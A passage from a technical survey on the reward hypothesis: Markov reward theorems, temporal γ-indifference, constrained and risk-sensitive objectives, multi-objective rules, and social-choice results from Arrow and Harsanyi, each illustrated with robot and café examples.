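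u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Since u(ε) = 0 and u(t) = r(t), this is the formula.

In the other direction, suppose the formula holds. Then u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every history, so it is the same for any two histories h₁ and h₂:

u(t·h₁) + γ(t)u(h₂) = u(t·h₂) + γ(t)u(h₁).

Dividing by 1 + γ(t) turns each side into the expected utility of a lottery, which gives the axiom for h₁ and h₂. Averaging extends the axiom to lotteries over histories. The other four axioms hold because u ranks lotteries by expected utility.

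The designer is free only to multiply all rewards by the same positive number. Unless the person is indifferent between all lotteries, only one value of γ(t) satisfies the axiom for each step. The designer therefore has to learn the discount factor from the person's preferences and can't choose it for convenience.

Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding these numbers. It sorts single steps and doubled steps by preference, then searches for a lottery as good as each. If one delivery is worth 10 and two in a row are worth 19, then 19 = 10 + γ × 10, so γ = 0.9. If a step has a reward of 0, doubling it doesn't determine γ, so one must instead put the step before something with a nonzero value. For ten observation-action pairs, the algorithm finds twenty numbers, a reward and a γ for each pair.

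### Ends, discounts and averages

The usual kinds of objective correspond to different values of γ(t). If γ(t) is the same number below 1 for every step, the objective is the ordinary discounted return. If γ(t) is 0 for steps that end a task, the objective is episodic, as in White's model. Many standard problems combine the two, with a constant factor during the task and 0 at the end, so their discount factor isn't strictly constant.

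If γ(t) = 1 everywhere, the agent maximises an undiscounted total, which may grow forever. Bowling and colleagues show that this covers average reward, where one judges a policy by its long-run reward per step. Suppose one policy receives a reward of −100 at the start and then 1 per step, while another receives 0.9 per step from the beginning. The first policy's total is higher after about a thousand steps and stays higher. In general, a policy with a higher average reward ends up with a higher total.

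The undiscounted total can rank one policy above another even when their long-run averages are equal. If one policy collects an extra 5 on the first day and the two are otherwise the same, its total stays 5 higher forever, but a person who cared only about the long-run average would be indifferent. Ranking policies by undiscounted total therefore preserves every strict preference based on averages and breaks some of the ties.

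### How the axioms fit together

Bowling and colleagues compare their axiom, temporal γ-indifference, with the earlier ones. Given the expected utility axioms, it is equivalent to additivity if γ(t) = 1, and to memorylessness if γ(t) may be any positive number.

| Axiom | Value of a step and what follows | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(τ) | Any positive number |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h) | 0 to 1 |
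| Additivity | r(t) + u(τ) | 1 |

Their statement of the equivalence with memorylessness also allows γ(t) = 0, but they prove the equivalence only for positive γ(t), and it fails at 0. A step with γ(t) = 0 makes all futures equally good, whereas memorylessness requires a better future to remain strictly better after any step. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) fixes this by revising the axiom so that an event either preserves the ranking of all futures or makes them all equally good, in which case it ends the task.

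The upper limit of 1 on the discount factor is a choice, and the proof of the Markov Reward Theorem doesn't use it. This limit excludes the agent on the cliff with a discount factor of 1.2, even though its preferences satisfied all of Pitis's axioms.

Memorylessness is easier to test on a real person than temporal γ-indifference. We only need to look for a step that reverses the person's ranking of two futures. Temporal γ-indifference involves the numbers γ(t), which are unknown until someone measures the person's preferences. This axiom is close to a restatement of the reward formula in terms of lotteries, so the proof takes only a few lines.

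Researchers have since adapted both axioms. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* uses a version of temporal γ-indifference with a single discount factor for all steps. Shakerinava and colleagues drop continuity but keep memorylessness, so each reward becomes a list of numbers and each multiplier becomes a matrix or zero. One compares two totals by the first entry in which they differ, as in dictionary order.

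### Tea after coffee, coffee after tea

Suppose a café customer wants tea after coffee and coffee after tea. She gives a sequence of drinks one point for the first drink and one for each change of drink, so coffee, tea, coffee, coffee scores 3. She ranks lotteries over sequences by their average score. Her preferences are easy to understand and satisfy all four expected utility axioms.

No Markov reward over drinks can express them. She prefers coffee then tea to coffee then coffee. By memorylessness, we can remove the first coffee from both, so tea must be better than coffee. But she also prefers tea then coffee to tea then tea, so coffee must be better than tea. With rewards and discount factors, the two preferences become

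γ(coffee)(r(tea) − r(coffee)) > 0
γ(tea)(r(coffee) − r(tea)) > 0.

Discount factors can't be negative, so the first line requires tea to have the higher reward and the second requires coffee to have it.

The algorithm for finding rewards wouldn't detect the problem, because it assumes that the axioms hold. A single tea scores 1 and two teas in a row also score 1, so the algorithm would set γ(tea) to 0, and it would do the same for coffee. Each drink would then have a reward of 1 and nothing after the first drink would count, so the rewards would rate every sequence of drinks as equally good.

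Adding the last drink to the state fixes the failure, as adding the morning's work did for the delivery robot. The states are now "nothing yet", "last had coffee" and "last had tea". A drink earns a reward of 1 if it is the first or differs from the previous one, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 1.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* gives a general rule for how much of the past the state needs in tasks with a fixed number of steps. The rule merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and they stay equivalent after any shared next step. Under the paper's conditions, no smaller memory supports a step-by-step evaluation of the preferences. If our café customer judges each moment only by the changes still to come, all histories that end in tea merge into one, and she needs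 to remember only her last drink.

### Designers who see more than the agent

So far, the reward has depended only on what the agent observes. But the goal usually belongs to a designer, who may have better information. Bowling and colleagues show that their theorem still holds when the designer's observations replace the agent's.

Suppose a robot waiter sees only an empty cup, while the café's till records each customer's last drink. The owner can reward the robot according to the till. This Markov reward expresses the owner's goal, but the robot sees that serving tea to someone with an empty cup sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0. Unless it remembers what it served, it can't learn to do better than guess. The theorem guarantees that the reward expresses the owner's goal, but not that the robot has enough information to achieve it.

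The designer also has to pass on the discount factor. Bowling and colleagues assume that the designer multiplies each reward by the earlier discount factors before sending it, so the agent still receives one number per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a delivery worth 10 on the first step earns about 0.05 on the fifty-first. The agent then needs a record of time to predict its rewards. Sending the reward and the discount factor separately would avoid this, and Bowling and colleagues mention it as a plausible alternative.

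### Trajectories, histories or prospects?

Pitis objected in 2019 that a trajectory leaves out what might have happened. He repeated the objection in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), after the newer theorems appeared. He doubts that, without further assumptions, rankings of trajectories should satisfy independence, or even the condition that nobody strictly prefers both A to B and B to A.

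Two robots cross a road unharmed. Both saw and did the same things, but one had a 1% chance of being hit and the other a 50% chance. If their owner cares only about collisions, this poses no problem, because the riskier crossing is a lottery with a higher chance of a collision and so ranks lower. But the owner may also think it was wrong to expose the robot to such a danger, even though it wasn't hit. A safe crossing is then worth less if a collision was likely. This violates independence, under which the value of one possible result doesn't depend on what the other possible results were.

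Prospects can represent the owner's view. In Pitis's theorem, the reward depends on the state and the action, so it can penalize an action that is dangerous in that state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's rewards can include the same penalty if their model is applied to one known environment and the owner ranks trajectories with the actual danger in mind. Bowling and colleagues' rewards can't include it unless the robot's observations reveal the danger, because the same observation and action could be safe in one town and deadly in another.

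They accept this limit because they want goals to be defined before any environment is specified. They criticise defining a goal as a ranking of policies, since this leaves the agent little to work out beyond carrying out the best policy. With a ranking of histories, the agent still has to discover which behaviour leads to good histories in its environment, which suits a general-purpose objective. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add that trajectories are simpler, because there are only countably many, while policies form a large continuous space.

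If a goal is defined without reference to an environment, its preferences must also cover histories that no environment could produce. Pitis refused to rank impossible games of chess, but temporal γ-indifference applies to every sequence of observations and actions.

The dispute affects the formula's justification more than the formula itself. Both sides arrive at a reward and a multiplier, and Pitis notes that the rewards he derives from prospects can also rank trajectories. Histories seem the better starting point when a person cares only about what happens, and prospects when the person also cares about the risks the agent took.

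Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, uses prospects to express something that rankings of histories exclude. He applies independence to chance events in the environment but not to the agent's own random choices, since an agent that makes a choice could have chosen differently. With further axioms about how the available options affect choices and their value, the agent must choose each action a with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)). Here Q(a) is the action's value, and β is a positive number that says how strongly the agent favours better actions. The value of being in the state is

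V = (1/β) ln Σₐ exp(βQ(a)).

If three actions are each worth 10 and β = 1, then V = 10 + ln 3, or about 11.1. A lottery that imposed one of the three at random would be worth only 10. Under Bowling and colleagues' assumptions, the choice and the lottery must be equally good, because they produce the same histories with the same probabilities.

The extra 1.1 is the value of having a choice. It is less clear that an agent should value choice in exactly this way. One of Pitis's axioms ties the probability of an action to the value lost by removing it, and he describes this as a strong assumption that much of his result depends on. He also warns that the axioms are unsuitable when actions are similar. The same formula would also add 1.1 for a robot with three buttons that all open the same door.

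### What did the theorem settle?

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling and colleagues, uses four assumptions to fix the meaning of Sutton's claim, then identifies the preferences for which it is true. Despite the title, the paper does not confirm or refute the claim itself, because the answer depends on what counts as a goal. If every ranking of histories counts, the café customer's preferences are a counterexample for Markov rewards over drinks. If only rankings that satisfy the five axioms count, the claim is true. No theorem can decide which rankings Sutton meant by "all of what we mean by goals and purposes."

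The theorem also concerns rewards that must rank every lottery over histories, so a reward for a single environment can succeed even when the axioms fail. If a café always serves coffee first and lets its customers choose only the second drink, a reward of 1 for tea ranks our customer's options correctly. Shakerinava and colleagues likewise note, about their own result, that a simpler reward may be enough for a specific task in a known environment. A violation of the axioms therefore rules out only a reward that works in every environment, which is what a general-purpose objective needs.

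David Abel, who worked on the 2023 theorem, has since treated it as one of many possible results. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the words of a language and preferences to their meaning. Two sets of rewards mean the same thing if they produce the same preferences, just as two sentences can describe the same event. Abel and Ho call the 2023 rule for comparing policies "just one choice" and list other ways to represent goals, including average rewards, logical formulas and computer programs that produce rewards. They suspect that every account of goals that relates to experience will describe some kind of preference relation, but they leave open which axioms that relation should satisfy.

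## Do limits on risk, hard constraints and competing goals fit into one reward?

Engineers often give an agent a limit on energy use, a penalty for risk or a rule that safety comes first. Many such goals break one of the five axioms behind the Markov Reward Theorem. A larger state fixes a goal that breaks only the axiom about time, as it did for the delivery schedule. It can't fix one that breaks independence or continuity, because rankings by expected return satisfy both axioms whatever the state contains.

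### A limit on average energy use

A solar-powered delivery robot earns a profit, r₁, and has an energy balance, r₂, which is the energy it collects minus the energy it uses. Its owner wants the highest expected profit for which the expected energy balance is at least 0. Researchers call a task of this kind a constrained MDP. Suppose the robot has three plans for the day, with profit and energy in brackets:

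- A, a normal round: (1, 0)
- B, a long round: (2, −1)
- C, a day of charging: (0, 1)

The owner prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. That preference reverses if a coin toss chooses between each of these plans and C. An even mixture of A and C has an expected result of (0.5, 0.5), and an even mixture of B and C has (1, 0). Both mixtures meet the limit, and the owner prefers the one with B because it earns more. This reversal violates independence. The surplus from charging offsets the deficit of the long round, so the value of B depends on what else might have happened.

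Continuity fails as well. Suppose plan D is a short round worth (0.5, 0), so the owner ranks A above D and D above B. Continuity then requires some mixture of A and B to be exactly as good as D. But a mixture with any chance of B has a negative expected balance and ranks below D, while A for certain ranks above it. Bowling and colleagues use similar examples against both axioms. They credit Csaba Szepesvári with showing that one can't, in general, turn a constrained MDP into an ordinary one.

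*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) points out that engineers often try anyway, choosing the weights by hand or by tuning. A reward of r₁ + λr₂ gives A a value of 1, B a value of 2 − λ and C a value of λ. If λ is below 1, the robot picks the long round and breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, it charges all day. If λ is 1, all three plans tie, so no weight makes A the single best plan. An algorithm can raise λ during training whenever the robot uses too much energy, but the limit still specifies the goal and the reward is only a tool for meeting it.

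Two separate rewards with a minimum for one of them, as in Miura's proposal, express the owner's goal, but using them means giving up expected utility.

### One day or the average of many

The owner's limit applies to an average, so the robot can run a deficit on half the days and still comply. That may be fine for a large fleet that shares its energy. An owner with a single robot and a small battery probably cares about each day's balance.

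That goal is different and easier to express. Suppose the owner scores each day by its profit, minus 10 if the day ends with a deficit. A then scores 1, B scores −8 and C scores 0. She still prefers A to B when each is mixed with C, because she scores each day before averaging. Her preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms, and a Markov reward can express them once the state includes the energy balance so far.

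"Keep the chance of a deficit below 5%" limits an average over days, though it is worded like a rule about single days, so it breaks independence again. A penalty of 10 for a deficit sets no such limit. The owner would accept a 5% chance of a deficit in exchange for an extra profit of 1, because the expected penalty is only 0.5.

A more general framework scores a policy by any function of how often it visits each state. An ordinary reward is the special case where this function is a weighted sum of the visit counts. *Generalizing Objective-Specification in Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, 2024) describes how the framework covers constraints, risk aversion, imitation and exploration. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies concave functions, and its examples include a safety constraint expressed as a penalty.

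Santos points out that this framework implicitly evaluates a policy as if over infinitely many trials, an assumption earlier work had already identified. Suppose a guard robot should divide its time equally between two halls. If it tosses a coin on the first night to choose a hall and stays there forever, its expected visit counts for the two halls are equal, so it gets a perfect score even though it never guards the other hall.

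### Penalties for variance

Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent whose owner dislikes variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses between an action worth 0 and an action worth 1. Suppose both first payoffs are equally likely, and the owner scores a policy by its mean total payoff minus λ times the variance of that total.

If the agent always takes the 1, its total is 1 or 2 and its score is 1.5 − 0.25λ. If it takes the opposite of its first payoff, its total is always 1 and its score is also 1. When λ is above 2, taking the opposite is best, but an agent that doesn't remember its first payoff can't do that.

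Bowling and colleagues attribute this to their axiom about time and say that a larger state solves it. Once the state records the first payoff, a reward can make the compensating policy best. But a variance penalty also breaks independence, and no change to the state can fix that. With λ = 3, a certain 2 scores 2 and a certain 1 scores 1, so the 2 ranks higher. Now suppose each is paid only if a coin lands heads, with 0 on tails. The gamble on 2 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores 1 − 3 × 1 = −2. The gamble on 1 scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25 and ranks higher. The owner would turn down an extra 1 on heads because it makes the results less even, which is a reason to doubt that the penalty describes what anyone wants.

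Economists usually model aversion to risk with a concave utility function, one that rises more and more slowly. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone who prefers a reliable total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, even though the gamble has a higher mean of 5.5. If utility is the square root of the total, the reliable 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66.

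These preferences satisfy all four expected utility axioms but break the axiom about time. After the agent has earned 100, the reliable 5 is worth √105, or 10.25, and the gamble is worth the average of √111 and √100, or 10.27, so the agent should now gamble. Adding the running total to the state solves the problem, because the reward for each step can then be the change in the square root of the total.

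Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can't do the same without such a record. Suppose two Markov rewards share the same states, actions and fixed discount factor of at least 0.5, and their returns rank all trajectories in the same order. Then one return is a positive affine transformation of the other, so both rewards imply the same attitude to risk. This rules out the exponential, square-root and quadratic utilities that economists use. The result covers all conceivable trajectories, including those a given environment makes impossible. In a tree-shaped environment, where each state has only one possible past, a designer can build in any attitude to risk, but the reward would fail in other environments.

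The fixed discount factor is essential to this result. Suppose the utility of an undiscounted total G is 1 − e^(−αG), where a larger α means more aversion to risk. If the next step earns r and the steps after it have utility U, the utility of the whole is

(1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr) U.

This is a reward plus a multiplier times the value of what follows, the same form that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derived from memorylessness. With variable multipliers, a Markov reward can therefore express this kind of risk aversion without a larger state. This works because past earnings never change which gamble is better under this utility function. A step with a negative r has a multiplier above 1, which Pitis permits but Bowling and colleagues don't.

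*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) uses an equivalent ranking. It maximises (1/β) log E[e^(βG)], where a negative β makes the agent avoid risk. For β near zero, this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so an owner who wants a variance penalty can approximate one without violating independence. The logarithm makes the equations for updating values non-linear and biases estimates from samples. We can drop it, as in the formula above, but the numbers then become extreme. With α = 1, a total of 50 gives a utility about 10⁻²² below the highest possible.

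*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* applies its risk measures to the rewards of individual steps, in both the objective and the constraints, whereas most methods apply them to the total reward. For example, a robot that always earns 0 in the morning and 10 in the afternoon has a certain total, but its rewards vary from step to step.

### Safety before speed

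A strict priority, or lexicographic ordering, considers a lower-ranked objective only when the higher-ranked ones are tied. Suppose an owner never accepts a higher chance of injuring someone for a faster delivery. She ranks a fast, safe delivery above a slow, safe one, and both above an injury. Any mixture of the fast delivery and the injury is worse than the slow delivery, however small the chance of injury, so continuity fails. The other three axioms hold, because mixing two options with the same alternative preserves ties and differences in expected safety. Bowling and colleagues note that Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 to extend von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to several dimensions.

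A very large penalty only approximates a strict priority on safety. If the robot receives a reward of -1,000,000 for an injury and 1 for each minute saved, it will accept a one-in-two-million chance of injury to save a minute. Many owners would accept that risk too. A robot with a strict priority on safety would stay in the depot if leaving carried any risk at all.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that even giving each policy an arbitrary score can't always represent a strict priority. Suppose a robot must put safety strictly before speed, and can be slow or fast at every level of safety along a continuum. If scores could represent this priority, the slow and fast policies at each level would have different scores, with a fraction somewhere between them. The intervals between these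 scores couldn't overlap for different levels, because every safer policy scores higher, so each level would have a different fraction. But this is impossible, because a continuum has more points than there are fractions.

A list of rewards in dictionary order, like the one Shakerinava and colleagues derived, expresses the priority of safety over speed. But in practice two estimates of safety are almost never exactly equal, so speed would hardly ever count. Ignoring small differences in risk avoids this but can make preferences intransitive. Suppose the owner ignores differences of up to one percentage point, and three policies have risks of 0%, 0.8% and 1.6%, with the riskier ones faster. She prefers the second to the first and the third to the second because they are faster, but the first to the third because it is safer.

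### Four rules for two returns

Skalse and Abate define a multi-objective task as a rule that ranks all policies by their expected returns on each of several rewards. They discuss four such rules. Suppose a robot's returns for speed and care are (10, 2) if it rushes, (2, 10) if it creeps and (5, 5) if it keeps a steady pace.

| Rule | Example | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|
| LexMax: strict priority | Speed first, then care | Rush |
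| MaxMin: highest worst return | The lower of speed and care | Steady |
| MaxSat: most thresholds met | At least 4 for each | Steady |
| ConSat: maximise one return above a threshold for another | Most care with speed of at least 2 | Creep |

They prove that a single Markov reward with the same discount factor can reproduce such a ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards does. None of the four rules meets this condition except in degenerate cases, such as a MaxMin task in which the same return is always the lowest. In the example, no weights favour the steady pace. If speed has weight w and care 1 − w, rushing is worth 2 + 8w, creeping 10 − 8w and the steady pace 5. At least one of rushing and creeping is therefore always worth 6 or more.

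The table leaves out randomized policies. A robot that tosses a coin each day to decide whether to rush or creep all day has expected returns of (6, 6), so MaxMin ranks it above the steady pace. This ranking violates the independence axiom, under which a mixture of two equally good options can't be better than either. It may also be the opposite of what the owner wanted, since the robot is now either careless or very slow every day. If she instead takes the lower of the two totals for each day and then averages over days, the coin toss scores 2 and the steady pace 5. This version satisfies the expected utility axioms and needs only running totals in the state.

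Skalse and Abate attribute the failure of MaxMin to the agent's lack of memory. If each action gives one unit of either reward, they say, the best choice may depend on how much of each the agent already has. That explanation fits an owner who wants balance within each day. But their definition uses expected returns, and for those, tossing a coin at every step works just as well as keeping track of past rewards.

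*RVPO* (2026) addresses a similar imbalance, which it calls constraint neglect. Averaging gives scores of 10 and 0 the same value as two scores of 5, so an agent can ignore one requirement and make up for it on another. *RVPO* therefore penalizes variance between the scores.

An agent can still learn a task that no Markov reward expresses. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for LexMax and ConSat. For any rule whose score changes smoothly with the returns, they also suggest computing how a small change in the policy would change the score, then adjusting the policy in the direction that raises it.

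### What the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate also introduce modal tasks, which depend on what is possible as well as on what happens, such as "always be able to return to the depot". The robot doesn't have to return, but it must not enter a courtyard whose door locks behind it. They define a modal reward as a function R(s, a, τ) of the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities, τ. For instance, the robot could get 1 for reaching the customer and −1 for entering any state from which it can't return to the depot.

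For a single known environment, the designer can fill in τ and obtain an ordinary Markov reward. But if the dependence on τ changes how policies are ranked, no single ordinary reward works in every environment. For example, if the courtyard door has a handle on the inside in one town but not in another, the same step should earn different rewards in the two towns.

Modal tasks need not break any of the five axioms. But they conflict with Bowling and colleagues' assumption that a goal ranks histories without reference to the environment, because two robots can have identical histories even when only one could have turned back.

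Adding "can still return" to the state makes the reward Markov again, but someone has to work out when it is true. Skalse and Abate object that listing by hand every state from which the robot can return requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is meant to do without. The objection is weaker for an agent that learns a map as it goes and can estimate for itself whether a way back exists. A designer could also call the robot back at random times and reward it for arriving, which tests the ability directly but wastes some trips.

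These tasks have practical uses. If a simulation underestimates some dangers, an agent trained in it only to avoid accidents may come too close to those dangers in the real world. Skalse and Abate suggest telling the agent to avoid states from which an accident could quickly follow.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms, or ways of stating an objective. One is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They settled the question for all 289 ordered pairs. Part of the result is a ladder on which each formalism is strictly more expressive than the one above it:

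| An objective may be | Something it adds |
|---|---|
| A Markov reward | |
| A reward machine | Deliver once a day, in either order |
| An average of any score for whole trajectories | Maximise the long-run average reward |
| Any score for expected visit counts | Succeed at least half the time, with no credit for more |
| Any ranking of expected visit counts | Strict priorities |
| Any ranking of policies | Behaviour in a cellar the robot never enters |

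The expected utility axioms hold for the first three rows. A designer who needs something from the rows below has to give up at least one axiom or, for the last row, the principle that policies with the same consequences are equally good.

Many formalisms can't be ranked from least to most expressive. Linear temporal logic states goals such as "eventually reach the door and never enter the pond". Every trajectory either satisfies such a formula or doesn't, so the formula can't strictly rank three guaranteed outcomes, as a Markov reward easily can. A long-run average can also rank them, but it ignores everything that happens in the first thousand steps. Subramani and colleagues show that five formalisms, including these two and reward machines, can each express something that the other four can't.

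They also argue, without proving it, that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. They suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable in general, but did not study how hard each one is to optimise.

Some of the expressive power is also more theoretical than practical. One proof uses rewards that make the return encode the entire trajectory, and then applies an arbitrary function to that return. With rewards from 0 to 8 and a discount factor of 0.1, rewards of 3, 1 and 4 add up to 3.14, so each digit is the reward at one step. A computer with finite precision soon loses the later digits. Another proof needs a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, or 1,600 rewards for twenty states and four actions.

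The comparison covers only policies without memory. If memory is allowed, two policies can have the same expected visit counts and still get different amounts of reward from a reward machine, so the ladder no longer holds. For example, the coin-tossing robot from the delivery schedule has the same expected visit counts as a robot that picks an order at random each morning and sticks to it, but a reward machine can give the coin-tossing robot less reward.

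### Is one reward enough?

In "Reward is enough" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argue that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its various abilities. In support, they write that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective and risk-sensitive methods as solutions to special cases. Such solutions, they argue, usually don't generalise, whereas a solution to the general problem also covers the special cases.

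Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that the problem with several rewards is the more general one, since a single reward is a list of length one. They accept that a single reward can represent a weighted sum, but point out that no choice of weights will produce certain compromises, such as the steady pace, and that a single number cannot represent strict priorities. Their disagreement with Sutton predates both papers. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that after a talk they gave in 2015, Sutton said that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

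Both sides claim too much about attitudes to risk. Silver and his co-authors are right about concave utilities if the state contains a running total, but wrong about variance penalties and limits on averages. The passages that Vamplew and his co-authors quote don't specify what the state must contain. In their post, they consider an agent that should maximise one objective once another has reached a threshold. They argue that something outside the agent would have to keep the totals, and that the agent would receive no reward until the end of the task. But if the state includes the totals, the agent's reward at each step can be the change in the final score, so this case alone doesn't require several rewards.

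Their argument about changing priorities is stronger. Suppose two routes score (6, 2) and (2, 6) for speed and care. With equal weights, both total 8. If the owner later decides that care counts double, an agent that has seen only the totals can't tell the routes apart and has to learn again, while one that has kept both scores can immediately calculate the new totals, 10 and 14. Vamplew and colleagues consider this flexibility important for keeping an agent in line with human preferences, which can change quickly.

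A defender of the single reward could include the objectives' current weights in the state and train the agent on many different weights, so that it still receives one number per step. This works only for changes the designer foresaw, but separate rewards also require foresight, because an objective has to be on the list before its weight can change. Either method can express the goal, so the disagreement here is about how an agent should learn.

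Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology, arguing that one signal could not combine animals' separate drives for hunger, thirst and avoiding pain. This is evidence about how nervous systems evolved, but it doesn't settle whether a single number could rank an animal's options. When separate rewards conflict, the agent still needs a rule for trading them off, and someone has to supply it. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that multi-objective methods also generally need more computation, and the amount grows with the number of objectives.

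### Leaving the trade-off open

Recent work tries to postpone the choice of a rule. In his Brussels doctoral dissertation, *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, Röpke (2026) calls it a common misconception that fixed weights can reduce any problem with several objectives to a problem with one. His main example is a traffic light that must balance waiting times, fairness between lanes, safety and emissions.

When nobody has stated the preferences in advance, an algorithm can search for the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy matches on every objective and beats on at least one. The rushing, creeping and steady robots are all on the front if we leave out coin tosses. Röpke's algorithm, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation, breaks the search into a series of constrained single-objective tasks, which standard methods can solve. He proves that it comes within a chosen distance of the front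 after finitely many tasks, with a known bound on the error at each stage.

A front based on averages can leave out the policy someone wants. If the only two policies are a reliable 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0, the front contains just the gamble, because its mean is higher. A person with a square-root utility would prefer the reliable 5 but never see it. Röpke therefore compares whole distributions of returns and defines a set that contains exactly the policies that are best for some risk-averse maximiser of expected utility. Such a person satisfies all four axioms and can decide how to weigh the objectives after seeing the available policies.

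Computing a set of policies in advance is worth the extra computation when priorities may change unpredictably. The traffic light may have to clear queues at rush hour and reduce emissions at night, but a single reward can handle that schedule if the state includes the time. Knowing the time doesn't help if the city council votes to give pedestrians more weight, but the set may already contain a policy that fits the new weights.

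## When can several objectives be added into one reward?

A set of policies postpones the choice of a trade-off, but an agent follows one policy at a time, so someone eventually has to combine the objectives. The designer of a single-task agent can tune the trade-off by hand, but a general-purpose agent keeps meeting new conflicts and needs a rule for resolving them. A household robot may serve two people who want different things, or one person who wants speed, care and a low electricity bill. *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) lists other cases in which several preference relations have to be combined into one, including a person who decides on behalf of their future selves or who is unsure which moral theory is right.

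### What rankings leave out

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol share a robot that has time for one job this evening.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Cook | Mend the bike | Tidy |
| Bob | Mend the bike | Tidy | Cook |
| Carol | Tidy | Cook | Mend the bike |

Majority voting doesn't give the robot a usable ranking. Two of the three people prefer cooking to mending, two prefer mending to tidying, and two prefer tidying to cooking, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

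We could instead give two points for a first choice and one for a second. All three jobs then tie on 3 points. But if Bob moves cooking above tidying, cooking gets 4 points and mending still has 3. Cooking now beats mending, although nobody has changed which of those two they prefer.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that every method has some fault of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists his conditions:

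- Unrestricted domain: the method works for any coherent individual rankings.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers A to B, the combined ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the combined ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.

With at least two people and at least three options, no method that always produces a complete and transitive ranking meets all four conditions. The theorem also applies when one owner's criteria take the place of the people.

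The last condition can require a terrible choice. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, take an example from the economist David Pearce that involves five kindergarten children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five children prefer x, but y is obviously better. The children's rankings of x and y don't show that four of them would lose only one toy each under y, while the fifth would die under x.

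Preferences over lotteries reveal how large one difference is compared with another. However, Peitler and Schlag point out that expected utility preferences don't avoid the impossibility if Arrow's other conditions stay in place. When x and y are the only options, anyone who prefers x ranks lotteries by their chance of x, however strong the preference is. Measuring its strength requires comparison with a third option, such as dying, but independence of irrelevant alternatives rules out considering one.

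### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) asked which combined preferences would be acceptable for one group of people with fixed preferences. Arrow's independence condition has no role here because it compares what a method would do for different sets of preferences.

Harsanyi's theorem has two assumptions. Each person's preferences and the combined preferences satisfy the four expected utility axioms. Pareto indifference also holds, so if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the combined preferences are indifferent too. The combined utility U must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

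U = c + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

Suppose only Alice and Bob now share the robot, and we want to give it a utility for each job.

| | Cook | Mend the bike | Tidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's utility | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bob's utility | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Robot, first proposal | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Robot, second proposal | 8 | 2 | 7 |

The first proposal is 8 times Alice's utility plus 2 times Bob's, but no weighted sum of their utilities produces the second. Alice and Bob are both indifferent between tidying for certain and a coin toss between the other two jobs. The coin toss is worth 5 to the robot, so Pareto indifference requires tidying to be worth 5 as well.

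Hänni's version of the general proof treats each utility function as a list of numbers, one for each outcome. Let w be what remains of the robot's list after we subtract the closest combination of the individual lists and a constant list. Then w is perpendicular to each individual list and to the constant list, which means that multiplying w by any of them, entry by entry, and adding the results gives zero.

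If we add a small multiple of w to the probabilities of a lottery that gives every outcome the same chance, we get another lottery, because the entries of w sum to zero. No person's expected utility changes, because w is perpendicular to each person's list. The robot's expected utility rises by the same multiple of the sum of the squares of w's entries. But under Pareto indifference it can't change when no person's does, so w must be zero, and the robot's utility is a weighted sum of the people's utilities plus a constant.

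For the second proposal, w is (−2/3, −2/3, 4/3). Adding 0.15w to an equal lottery raises the chance of tidying by 0.2 and lowers the chance of each of the other two jobs by 0.1. Alice and Bob still expect 0.5 each, but the robot's expected utility rises by 0.4.

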